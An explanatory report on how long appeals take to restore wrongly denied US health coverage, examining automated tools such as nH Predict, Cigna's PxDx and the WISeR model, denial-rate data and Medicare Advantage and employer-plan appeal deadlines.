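# Automated Denials That Cause Harm Before an Appeal Can Finish

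## What remedy latency is

Remedy latency is the time between when a denial of a benefit takes effect and when a successful appeal restores it. The term applies wherever an insurer or public agency can stop someone's care or income and that person can appeal. It matters most for people who cannot wait. Someone who loses nursing care and wins it back a week later may already have been harmed by going without it. Most of the evidence comes from US health insurance for older people.

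### Medicare, its private plans and their denials

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. By law it pays only for care that is "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating illness or injury, a requirement known as medical necessity. Ziegler (2026), in *AI-Generated Denials*, points out that neither Congress nor the responsible agencies have ever given the phrase a binding definition, so whether care is covered depends heavily on who applies it.

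In traditional Medicare the government runs the coverage directly, while in Medicare Advantage private insurers deliver the benefits in return for a fixed payment per member. *Medicare Advantage in 2026* (Freed, Biniek and colleagues, 2026) counts 35 million people in these private plans, 55% of those eligible. Two companies, UnitedHealth Group and Humana, cover 46% of them. The fixed payment gives insurers a reason to refuse care, because they keep whatever they don't spend and lose money if they approve a lot of expensive treatment. Congress partly intended this. Ziegler recounts that doctors who earned a fee for each service had an incentive to order too many, and the fixed payment was meant to counter that by giving insurers the opposite incentive.

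Utilization review is the process insurers use to decide whether to pay for what a doctor recommends. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reviews by when they happen. Prior authorization comes before the care, and concurrent review comes during it. In a facility, concurrent review is called continued-stay review, a repeated check on whether the insurer will keep paying. Prior authorization is routine in Medicare Advantage, the private plans, and rare in traditional Medicare. Medicare Advantage plans made 1.7 prior authorization decisions per member in 2024, compared with about two per hundred people in traditional Medicare, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The gap may narrow, because in January 2026 the government began testing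 AI-assisted prior authorization for selected services in traditional Medicare in six states. *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (Bair, 2026) describes prior authorization as a policy instrument that, among other things, sets how quickly patients get covered care.

Both kinds of review strongly affect post-acute care, which is the nursing, rehabilitation or home care that follows a hospital stay. Much of it takes place in skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily skilled nursing or therapy, usually for a limited period. A patient may need prior authorization to enter one and then face continued-stay review every few days. If the insurer denies the continued stay, the patient loses coverage for care they are already receiving.

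A denial can be total or partial. KFF gives the example of an insurer that approves ten therapy sessions out of fourteen. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, 7.7% of the total, and refused nearly three-quarters of those outright. An appeal asks someone to reverse the denial. In Medicare Advantage the ordinary appeal has five stages: the insurer itself, an outside review body, an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal court. A faster route exists for patients whose coverage is about to end. The facility must give them a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which, as CMS's *FFS & MA NOMNC/DENC* explains, includes instructions for requesting a quick decision from a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body under contract to Medicare. (CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, is the federal agency that runs the program.)

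### Four dates

Four dates fix how much good an appeal can do.

1. The decision date, when the insurer or agency decides against the person.
2. The effective date, when payment or care actually stops.
3. The point of no return, when harm sets in that nobody can undo.
4. The restoration date, when a successful appeal brings the benefit back.

Remedy latency is the time from the effective date to the restoration date. The time a person can hold out is the time from the effective date to the point of no return. An appeal prevents lasting harm only if remedy latency is shorter than the time the person can hold out.

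Some of this is already in the law. For plans that combine Medicare with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, the federal rules reproduced by CustomsMobile require a denial notice to give the decision date and the effective date separately. They also require a fast decision when the standard wait could seriously jeopardize a patient's life, health or "ability to attain, maintain, or regain maximum function". This is in effect a test of whether the point of no return is near, and applying it requires a forecast. No notice can state when that point will come, and people often learn when it was only after it has passed. Some harms don't really have a single point of no return. A patient may lose strength over weeks, for example, so choosing one day is a simplification.

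The effective date is the easiest of the four to move. If the appeal finishes before coverage stops, there is little or no latency. A 2001 CMS proposal for private Medicare plans, described in the Federal Register (2003), would have given patients at least four days' notice and required the whole appeal to take place within those four days. Medicaid gets a similar result in a different way. Under the rule in the eCFR, an agency must generally continue services until the hearing decision if the person asks in time.

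### An invented case, and a reported one

This invented example follows the steps in the federal rule on fast appeals, as FindLaw prints it. An 81-year-old woman is in a skilled nursing facility after a stroke. On Tuesday 10 March 2026 her insurer decides that she no longer needs daily therapy, and the facility gives her a notice that coverage will end on Thursday 12 March. Her son appeals on Wednesday morning, before the noon deadline. On Thursday afternoon the Quality Improvement Organization sides with the insurer, relying on therapy notes that overstate how steady she is. The family cannot pay the facility's daily rate, so she goes home on Friday. That day her son requests a second review, which can take up to fourteen days under the rule. After reading a fuller report from her therapist, the reviewers reverse the denial six days later, on Thursday 19 March.

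On Monday 16 March she had fallen in her bathroom and broken a hip.

The latency was seven days, and she could hold out for four. The second review contained no errors and was quick by the standards of official appeals. If the family had had $3,150 in savings, enough for seven days at $450 a day, she would have stayed in the facility until the reversal arrived on the same Thursday, and the insurer would have had to reimburse what the family paid. She would have avoided the lasting harm even though the denial, the appeal and the latency were the same. How long a person can hold out depends on money and on who is at home, as well as on the illness.

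A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group describes a similar sequence. In Ziegler's account of the complaint, Carol Clemens entered a skilled nursing facility after a life-threatening collapse and learned on 28 December 2023, ten days into her stay, that her insurer would stop paying. She could not eat solid food or walk without help, and her doctor had prescribed a stay until at least 18 January. She appealed, and the company turned her down within a day. She went home on 3 January, fell three days later and suffered a severe brain bleed. These are allegations, and a fall can happen inside a facility too. Still, the case illustrates that a fast appeal does not necessarily mean a short latency, because a wrong decision leaves the benefit cut off while the patient goes on to the next stage.

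### Why accuracy cannot make up for lateness

Suppose 100 people wrongly lose care they urgently need, and all of them appeal. One reviewer is always right but reaches only 40 of them before the harm becomes permanent. A faster, less careful reviewer catches only 80 of the 100 errors, but does so in time, and so spares twice as many people lasting harm. The faster reviewer may also restore some benefits to people who weren't entitled to them, and a full comparison would have to count those mistakes. Still, for the 60 people the first reviewer reaches too late, a correct ruling can bring little more than money or an apology.

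Published figures on appeals mostly leave out how long a reversal took. According to KFF, insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that patients or their doctors appealed in 2024. Appealing seems worth the trouble, though some of the original requests may only have lacked paperwork. A reversal the next morning counts the same in this figure as one that comes after the patient has gone home without treatment.

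Scholarship on challenging automated decisions has a similar gap. Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists five ways a challenge can fail: the person gets no reasons, gets reasons without the evidence to test them, has evidence but nowhere to take it, finds a forum with no standards for deciding, or wins and sees no correction. The list does not include a correction that comes too late. The last failure is the closest, but the woman in the invented case did get her correction, and she could have had all five things Stewart asks for and still have broken her hip on the Monday.

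The two problems can make each other worse. Among the 168 legal disputes that Stewart coded, 17 of the 28 in which the challengers had no access to evidence were still unresolved, compared with 31 of the 140 in which they had some. Stewart reads this as a hint that fights over evidence cause delay. It is only a hint because the sample is limited to disputes that somebody managed to bring, and a single researcher coded them. Gavoor and Platt (2025) argue in *Agency Delay and the Courts* that judges and scholars lack a coherent framework for deciding when an agency's delay becomes unlawful and what to do about it.

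### Which harms a later payment repairs

The simplest way to sort the harms of a wrongful denial is by how much a payment after the appeal would repair them.

For a family that has already paid the bill, repayment undoes nearly all of the harm, because the family was only temporarily out of pocket. US insurance law relies heavily on this situation. The fast-appeal rule makes patients liable for care after the cutoff date and orders repayment if they win, which works well for people who had the money to pay for that care.

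Debt and eviction are harder cases because back payment can clear the arrears but does not return a lost flat to the tenant. Interest and a damaged credit record may also remain after the error is corrected. These are the usual risks when an agency cuts off income rather than care. The harm may become irreversible on the day the rent falls due or some months later.

In post-acute care, the typical harm is lost function. A patient relearning to walk can lose function with every missed week of therapy, and may regain only part of it when therapy resumes. Acentra QIO, one of the organizations that decide the fast appeals, reports that patients often have significant mobility impairments when they receive the notice, and worse ones when they receive a second notice during the same stay. Patients who receive a second notice are those whose stays continued, and they were probably sicker to begin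 with, so the second finding doesn't show that notices make patients worse. The data do show that many of these patients have little mobility left to lose.

A missed treatment window is even worse, because the treatment itself loses its value. Medicare Advantage plans commonly require prior authorization for chemotherapy, and if approval comes after a cancer has spread, the treatment may no longer work.

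Once a patient dies, a coverage dispute can only be about money. Under the rules for combined Medicare and Medicaid plans, a plan dismisses a pending request for coverage when the patient dies, unless the estate or someone else still has a financial interest in it.

Lawyers call an injury irreparable harm when no later payment or court order can repair it. Death and missed treatment windows clearly qualify, as do many losses of function. Debt qualifies only in some cases. The kind of benefit denied does not alone determine whether the harm is irreparable, since denying the same week of nursing care left one version of the invented family with a refundable bill and the other with a broken hip.

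### What automation adds

Remedies often came too late long before software, but automation speeds up denials much more than the review that could reverse them. Mello and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 37% of large health insurers reported using AI for prior authorization, and they warn that the technology could make it "cheaper and easier to deny or delay care". They also expect it to help doctors write appeals and to speed up approvals, which are the great majority of decisions. The problem is therefore confined to denials, and US rules slow some of those by requiring a physician to review any denial a Medicare Advantage insurer makes on grounds of medical necessity. It is disputed how much the physician adds to the output of a tool such as nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care.

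*Decision Time* (Susser, 2022) warns that faster decisions may bring "displacement", a shift of burdens from one part of a process to another. The hours an insurer saves can become hours that patients, doctors and reviewers spend on appeals. Prior authorization already takes up 13 hours of physician and staff time a week, according to an American Medical Association survey reported by Physicians Practice (2026), and two in five practices employ someone who works on nothing else. Reviewers can also fall behind. Suppose an appeals office that can decide 50 cases a day begins to receive 60. After thirty days it has a backlog of 300 cases, or six days' work, and everyone who files waits six more days, including people whose denials involved no software. If the law forbids the office to run late, reviewers must spend less time on each case instead.

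It is less clear than the public debate suggests whether automation has increased denials. In the physicians' survey, three-quarters said that denials had risen over five years, and six in ten worried that AI was driving the rise. Medicare Advantage insurers' overall denial rate rose only modestly, from 5.7% of requests in 2019 to 7.7% in 2024. The rise was steeper where waiting does the most harm. Ziegler notes that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care went from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The timing fits the spread of prediction tools, but it does not show that they caused the increase.

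Automation also means that errors are no longer independent. Human reviewers make different mistakes from one another, but a program, as Stewart observes, makes identical decisions across thousands of cases. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) gives the example of tools that assess when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital, which rarely have data on who will be there to help at home. A tool without that data will tend to err in the same direction for everyone who lives alone. Each of them can appeal, but a successful appeal corrects only that patient's case and does not change the program.

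One advantage of uniform errors is that they form a pattern, and whoever finds it can fix the errors for everyone at once, but finding it can take a long time. In 2016 the Australian government replaced manual fraud detection in its welfare system with an automated scheme known as Robodebt. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the truth about the scheme came out only years later.

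## How algorithms enter coverage decisions

A program can help end someone's care without issuing a denial. It may only estimate how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, or check whether two codes on a bill match, and leave the decision to a person. When critics object to such tools, insurers usually answer that a doctor made the decision. The strength of that answer depends on what the doctor reviewed, how long the review took, and what happened before the case reached the doctor.

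### nH Predict

The best-documented tool is nH Predict. It belongs to naviHealth, which manages post-acute care for insurers. UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, reconstructed how the tool works from internal documents and interviews with former employees. A naviHealth case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, other illnesses and living situation, then answers questions about daily life, such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The program finds similar people in a database of 6 million past patients and, within minutes, produces an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, the estimate was 17 days.

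The fullest official description is in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which the company filed in February in the lawsuit that includes Carol Clemens. It lists further outputs: the physical function a patient is likely to regain, how much therapy they will need, their risk of returning to hospital, the help they will need after leaving, and where similar patients went next. All the data come from stays in skilled nursing facilities.

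Length of stay is hard to predict because it depends on more than a patient's medical condition. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that some patients leave a nursing home because they can't pay or have poor insurance. A model trained on those departures will treat them as normal recoveries. naviHealth says its database includes other Medicare Advantage members, so stays that insurers cut short may be lowering the estimates for later patients. The company hasn't disclosed enough about the data for outsiders to tell. It also couldn't point to a peer-reviewed study comparing the predicted dates with patients' outcomes.

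Even an unbiased estimate of the average stay would be too short for many people. If the tool correctly predicts that patients like Mrs. Smith stay 17 days on average, some of them will still need 30, and the information available at admission may do little to distinguish them from the rest.

Several former naviHealth employees nevertheless thought the tool was useful because it helped them understand what patients would need. One supported it because it was meant to get patients home sooner, since patients usually want to be at home and are less likely to catch infections there. The employees objected to how managers used the discharge date it predicted.

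### A guide or a target

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days. For 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the program predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay no more than 101. If one patient needed five extra days, the other nine would have to leave a combined four days early.

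Former case managers said they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing its goals, including those for length of stay and paperwork deadlines. A training document suggested a reply for staff to give when a nursing home thought a patient was unsafe to leave. They were to explain that the projection already adjusted for how ill the patient was, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

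Lawyers for the patients suing UnitedHealth allege in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026) that employees were not allowed to depart from the tool's recommendations and that the company disciplined or dismissed those who did. The lawyers also list stays for which coverage ended after roughly 8 to 19 days, but the list alone doesn't show that the tool set the end dates. Showing that would require comparing each patient's predicted date with the date on which payment stopped.

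Ross and Herman documented the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder. nH Predict estimated that she would need 16.6 days of care, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the estimate in concluding that she no longer qualified for coverage. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". The medical director's citation is the strongest single piece of evidence that the estimate was part of a doctor's reasoning. But the case dates from 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and Walter's insurer was a different company, Security Health Plan.

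UnitedHealth Group says that its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. If they can't establish that a patient still qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who review the patient's records against Medicare's criteria. The company says these doctors do not rely on nH Predict and that coordinators have not used the tool for prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that coordinators used it in some way before then. naviHealth told Ross and Herman that the targets were one of several performance measures and that nobody applied them to an individual patient's care. In Medical Xpress (2023), a naviHealth spokesperson called the predictions "estimates only". At the time, the company's website advertised that its technology could significantly reduce insurers' spending on unnecessary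 care.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because UnitedHealth's defence concerns who makes the final denial, while much of the STAT reporting concerns the people who prepare the file and decide whether to ask for more days. A physician could sign every denial and still depend on what a coordinator under pressure chose to send and recommend. Some physicians may not have read even that. In 2021, after employees complained that a reviewer kept overruling their requests to extend care, a supervisor told them that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior naviHealth manager said that the company was unaware of such complaints and trained reviewers to read the whole file.

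Records of how naviHealth rated its coordinators would help settle the matter. UnitedHealth opposed handing them over in its February filing, arguing that coordinators do not make denials, but it agreed to produce the criteria it used to rate medical directors.

### How a review date could change the outcome

UnitedHealth accepts that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule continued-stay reviews, but says the coordinator makes the final decision on the dates. On the chosen date, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either extends coverage or refers the case to a doctor. It seems to follow from this procedure that nH Predict's estimate could affect who loses coverage even if no doctor sees it, but UnitedHealth does not concede this inference.

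Suppose a patient needs 30 days of care, and each review carries a 5% chance that the insurer wrongly ends her coverage. If her first review falls on day 10 and others follow every five days, she goes through four reviews before day 30 and has about a 19% chance of losing coverage too soon. If the first review falls on day 20, she goes through two and the chance is about 10%. The reviewing doctors are equally careful in both cases, but an estimate that leads to an earlier first review gives them more chances to make a mistake.

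The real chance of error may be much lower than 5%, and it probably changes as a patient recovers. Insurers also have to review stays at some point, or they would keep paying for people who no longer need the care. But while a review that comes too late leaves the insurer paying for unnecessary days, one that comes too early makes the patient prove again that she is still ill, and a wrong denial ends her coverage sooner.

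The tentative discharge date may also shape what patients and staff expect. In a training document, naviHealth told case managers to discuss the date with patients and facility staff on the first visit, and to talk to them again 24 to 48 hours before a denial. UnitedHealth considers early planning a benefit because it gives families time to arrange home care or safety equipment. That is true if the date is about right, but if it is too early, everyone has spent two weeks preparing for the wrong day.

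### UnitedHealthcare's denial rates

The most detailed figures on post-acute denials come from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the subcommittee's majority staff. They obtained data and internal documents from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance business), Humana, and CVS (the owner of Aetna). The table shows the share of admission requests that each insurer initially denied.

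| Insurer and type of facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care hospital | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

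UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing rose ninefold between 2019 and 2022. Multiplying each year's rate by the number of requests gives an increase from about 3,000 denials to about 34,000. The insurer's denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6% over the same period, so the change was not visible in the figures that insurers had to publish.

The subcommittee's staff connect the rise to naviHealth and call 2022 the first full year in which it managed these admissions for UnitedHealthcare. But according to UnitedHealth's court filing, naviHealth began working for the insurer in July 2019. If so, the data cover almost no time before naviHealth started, and the rate kept rising for three years afterward. NaviHealth's role may have grown in stages, since a UnitedHealthcare committee agenda from March 2021 mentions "moving" post-acute services to it.

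Other rows of the table make it harder to blame nH Predict in particular. UnitedHealthcare's denials also rose steeply for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals, where the company says it does not use the tool. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, but its denial rate for skilled nursing was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. These numbers fit a general tightening of coverage at UnitedHealthcare better than they fit one forecasting program.

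Also, the figures are for denied admissions, whereas the dispute over nH Predict is mainly about ending stays that have already begun. The plaintiffs' lawyers conflate the two when they cite the insurer's overall 2022 denial rate for post-acute admissions as the share of cases in which it refused continued care that doctors thought necessary.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found more direct evidence about a different program. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that staff had to review. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the test sped up handling but also led to "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. The minutes attributed the increase to evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. That may be right, and some of the earlier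 approvals may have been mistakes. As the subcommittee reads the document, clinicians still made the denials but made more of them when they used the model.

An algorithm can also save an insurer money without increasing the share of admissions it denies. In April 2021 CVS introduced an AI system to reduce its spending on skilled nursing facilities, expecting to save about $4 million a year. Seven months later it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years. CVS's denial rate for admissions to those facilities stayed close to 19% throughout.

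The inquiry is continuing. According to LeadingAge (2026), an association that represents nursing homes and other providers, two senators on the subcommittee wrote to the same three insurers for more information in July 2026, after federal inspectors reported that barriers to post-acute care had continued and in some cases worsened.

### Cigna's PxDx

The insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to compare the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. The system makes no forecast. If the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for the procedure, the company pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor, who can reject it. Cigna adopted PxDx more than a decade before the system attracted public attention. A former official who helped conceive it told ProPublica that the team thought it might fall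 into a "legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

The controversy is about how the doctors handled the mismatches. Insurance laws and regulations require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that Cigna's doctors signed off denials in batches without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor told them. From internal records, they calculated that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would have taken 20 hours at the average pace.

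Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, though a simple one without machine learning. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company also said that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. It is difficult to see how anyone could review a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds. That may be enough time to check whether a code appears on a list, but a doctor who does only that adds little to what the software has already done.

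Cigna's better argument is that PxDx comes into play only after the patient has been treated and the doctor has sent the bill. It applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Nobody loses a week of therapy because of PxDx, so the harm differs in kind from Frances Walter's. The direct harm is at worst an unexpected bill, which a later payment can mostly repair. Cigna says that most patients whose claims it denies this way owe nothing extra. Some of those who do owe money may put off their next test, which would be a less direct medical harm.

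The case against PxDx is therefore weaker on harm than on human review. With nH Predict, the possible harm is grave, but how much doctors defer to the program is disputed.

### WISeR in traditional Medicare

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model is the government's test of AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare. It runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to last six years. CMS hired private technology companies to screen requests for services it considers prone to waste or fraud. These services include skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators, steroid injections for back pain and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. CMS excluded emergency care and services that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed.

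A doctor sends the patient's records to the company assigned to that state, which uses software to compare them with Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS promised decisions on ordinary requests within three days. The software may support an approval, but only a clinician can refuse a request. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit with more evidence as often as they like. The doctor can also treat the patient without prior authorization, and the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. Providers who do this bear the financial risk, and those unwilling to take it will make the patient wait.

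Critics object most to paying WISeR contractors a share of the spending they avert. If the share were 10%, a contractor would earn $1,000 by stopping a $10,000 operation and nothing by approving it. Medicare Advantage insurers have a similar incentive, but unlike the contractors, they insure the patients and may have to pay for further care if a patient gets worse.

CMS defends the arrangement by pointing out that the companies' pay is adjusted for the quality and speed of their decisions, and that their work is audited. It has a good case that some of the spending needs checking. Medicare's annual spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, and it is hard to believe that patients' wounds account for the increase. The case for making someone with a painful back wait for an injection is less obvious. How well the pay adjustments work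 will depend on whether CMS can recognize wrongful refusals, which may be hard to find in the data when patients give up after being refused.

### How common such tools are

In the 2024 survey behind the 37% figure for prior authorization, 84% of 93 large health insurers in 16 US states said they used AI for some operational purpose, according to Stanford Health Policy. The 84% figure is a poor measure of automated denials because it includes uses unrelated to coverage decisions. The 37% figure may also leave out some relevant tools, since an insurer that shared Cigna's view that PxDx is not AI could deny hundreds of thousands of claims with the help of similar software and truthfully answer that it used no AI to do so.

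Counting insurers also understates how many people one program can affect, because several insurers may hire the same vendor. Ross and Herman estimated in 2023 that naviHealth worked for plans covering more than 15 million people, about half of Medicare Advantage enrollees at the time.

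## Deadlines and real waiting times for prior-authorization appeals

When an insurer refuses care that has not yet begun, the refusal takes effect at once, because most patients cannot afford to start treatment without approval. Remedy latency therefore begins on the day of the refusal, when the patient has already waited for the insurer's first answer. Federal rules limit both that wait and most stages of the appeal, but the limits depend on the type of insurance and on whether the case counts as urgent. (Fast appeals against the end of a stay already under way have their own timetable.)

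### Medicare Advantage, stage by stage

A Medicare Advantage plan has 72 hours to answer an urgent, or "expedited," request. The limit for a standard request fell from 14 calendar days to seven at the start of 2026, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The plan can extend either limit by up to 14 days if the patient asks or, in some circumstances, if the plan itself wants more time. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Oklahoma tells doctors in *We’re Reducing Prior Authorization Response Times for Medicare Members* (2025) that it may take the extra days when it asks for more clinical information.

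If the plan refuses, the patient or the doctor has 65 days to request a reconsideration, in which the plan reviews its own decision. According to Medicare's guide for patients, *Appeals in Medicare health plans*, the plan must finish within 30 days in a standard case and 72 hours in an urgent one, though in some cases it can again take up to 14 more days.

A plan that upholds any part of its refusal must send the case to an outside reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. Since May 2026 the reviewer has been C2C Innovative Solutions, a company under contract to CMS. C2C's *Medicare Health Plan Reconsideration Procedures Manual* (2026) gives the plan 24 hours to send an urgent file. In a standard case, the plan must send the file within its 30-day limit. C2C then has the same time limits as the plan had. Automatic forwarding helps people who are too ill to keep filing forms. According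 to KFF, federal health inspectors have suggested that it may also lead plans to review appeals more carefully, because they know an outsider will see them next.

After the outside review, decisions no longer have deadlines. A patient can take a dispute worth at least $200 to an administrative law judge and then to the Medicare Appeals Council, but CMS's flow chart, *Organization Determination/Appeals Process*, shows no statutory time limit for either. The patients' guide tells people to go to the Council if the judge doesn't decide in time, which is puzzling without a time limit. The last stage is a federal court, for disputes worth at least $1,960, but few people can put off urgent treatment long enough to reach it.

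Medicare sets shorter limits for drugs that a doctor administers, which include many chemotherapy drugs. The plan has 72 hours to make a standard first decision and seven days to reconsider it, and the outside reviewer has another seven days. A dispute over such a drug can therefore end within 17 days, compared with 67 days for an operation.

### Employer and marketplace plans

A Labor Department regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Claims procedure*, covers most employer plans. The plan has 72 hours to decide an urgent request and 15 days to decide a standard one, and it can extend the 15 days once, by another 15, for reasons outside its control. After a denial, the patient has 180 days to appeal to the plan. The plan must decide an urgent appeal within 72 hours and a standard one within 30 days, or within 15 days per round if it requires two rounds. If the dispute depends on medical judgment,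 the patient can generally get external review by an independent organization, but must request it. The organization has 45 days to decide, or 72 hours in an urgent case.

Insurers that sell individual policies on the federal marketplace have the same 72 hours and 15 days for their first decisions. The 2024 federal rule that introduced the seven-day limit exempted them because, according to JD Supra, they have their own claims and appeals rules. They can therefore legally take up to 15 days to make a first decision that a Medicare Advantage plan must make within seven.

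The table gives each limit in days. The figures in brackets include the longest extensions described so far or, for urgent employer cases, the extra time allowed when information is missing. The totals assume the patient appeals on the day of each refusal.

| Stage | Medicare Advantage, urgent | Medicare Advantage, standard | Employer plan, urgent | Employer plan, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
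| First decision | 3 (17) | 7 (21) | 3 (5) | 15 (30) |
| Plan reviews its own refusal | 3 (17) | 30 (44) | 3 | 30 |
| Plan sends the file on | 1 | included above | no fixed limit | no fixed limit |
| Outside review | 3 (17) | 30 (44) | 3 | 45 |
| **Total** | **10 (52)** | **67 (109)** | **9 (11)** | **90 (105)** |
| Judge, Appeals Council or court | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

An urgent Medicare Advantage case can thus take 10 days without anyone breaking a rule, and seven of those days are remedy latency. Reaching 52 days would require three separate extensions. The insurer and the reviewer are supposed to extend only in the patient's interest, so 52 days is the maximum rather than the expected wait.

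The 2026 reform shortened the longest standard path without extensions by only seven days, from 74 to 67. The whole reduction comes before the refusal, so a patient who appeals can still wait 60 days afterward, as in 2025.

### Who decides that a case is urgent

Moving a case to the urgent timetable saves far more time than the reform did. Medicare Advantage treats a case as urgent if the standard wait could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery, which is much the same test that the combined Medicare and Medicaid plans use. The plan can refuse a patient's request for a fast decision if it judges that the case doesn't meet this test, but it must treat the case as urgent if a doctor tells it that waiting poses this danger.

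Employer plans work in much the same way. Someone acting for the plan judges urgency as a "prudent layperson" would, but the plan must treat a request as urgent if a physician who knows the patient's condition says it is. The employer rule also covers severe pain that only the requested treatment can adequately control. For example, if a man with a trapped nerve is stable but can't sleep for the pain, his doctor can get him an answer from an employer plan within 72 hours because of the pain alone, whereas in Medicare Advantage the doctor would have to say that waiting endangers his health or recovery. Many doctors would probably be willing to say so, but it is a harder claim to make.

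Insurers have some reason to worry about overuse of urgent requests, since reviews would slow down if every request were marked urgent. Priority Health's *Reminder*, sent to doctors in April 2026, asks them to file a request as standard if the patient can wait seven days. But in some programs, urgent requests seem to be very rare. Wisconsin DHS's *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting Year 2025* records 165,012 standard requests to the state's Medicaid program and 10 urgent ones. At Memorial Hermann Health Plan, a Texas insurer with Medicare Advantage members, urgent requests made up 11% of the total. The two programs cover different people and services, but it is hard to believe that only 10 Medicaid patients in Wisconsin needed a quick answer that year.

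If a Medicare Advantage plan decides that a request isn't urgent, it moves the request to the standard timetable, which starts from the day the request arrived. Under the rule on FindLaw, the plan must promptly tell the patient orally and send a letter within three days. The patient can then file a fast complaint or resubmit the request with a doctor's support. Resubmitting is usually the better choice, because the plan must accept the doctor's judgment that the request is urgent.

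If a plan downgrades a reconsideration from expedited to standard, the next stage of appeal can slow down too. Under C2C's manual, the plan decides which type of appeal it is, and C2C handles it at the speed the plan used unless the plan filled in the form wrongly. The patients' guide, however, promises a fast decision if the outside reviewer finds that waiting may endanger the patient. A patient who relies on that promise could wait 30 days for a review that should have taken three days.

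### Incomplete and unanswered requests

Missing paperwork can delay decisions on both urgent and standard requests. For an urgent request, an employer plan has 24 hours to say what it needs, the patient gets at least 48 hours to supply it, and the plan then has 48 hours to decide. That adds up to five days if the patient is given the minimum and both sides use all their time. For a standard request, the patient gets at least 45 days, which protects people whose records are hard to obtain, and the plan's deadline is paused until they respond. A patient who needs all 45 days could wait 75 days for a first decision and 150 days for the end of external review.

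Medicare Advantage plans are not supposed to refuse a request automatically because documents are missing. According to C2C's manual, a plan that has only the patient's own description must decide on that basis, and the burden is generally on the plan to show that the patient isn't entitled to the care. The manual's rules on who can file an appeal are much stricter. If a daughter appeals for her mother without a valid form appointing her as representative, the plan should not begin its review until the form arrives, and it dismisses the appeal if the form never does. The mother's doctor can file instead. The Department of Labor advises that in urgent cases under employer health plans, the treating physician can represent the patient without any form.

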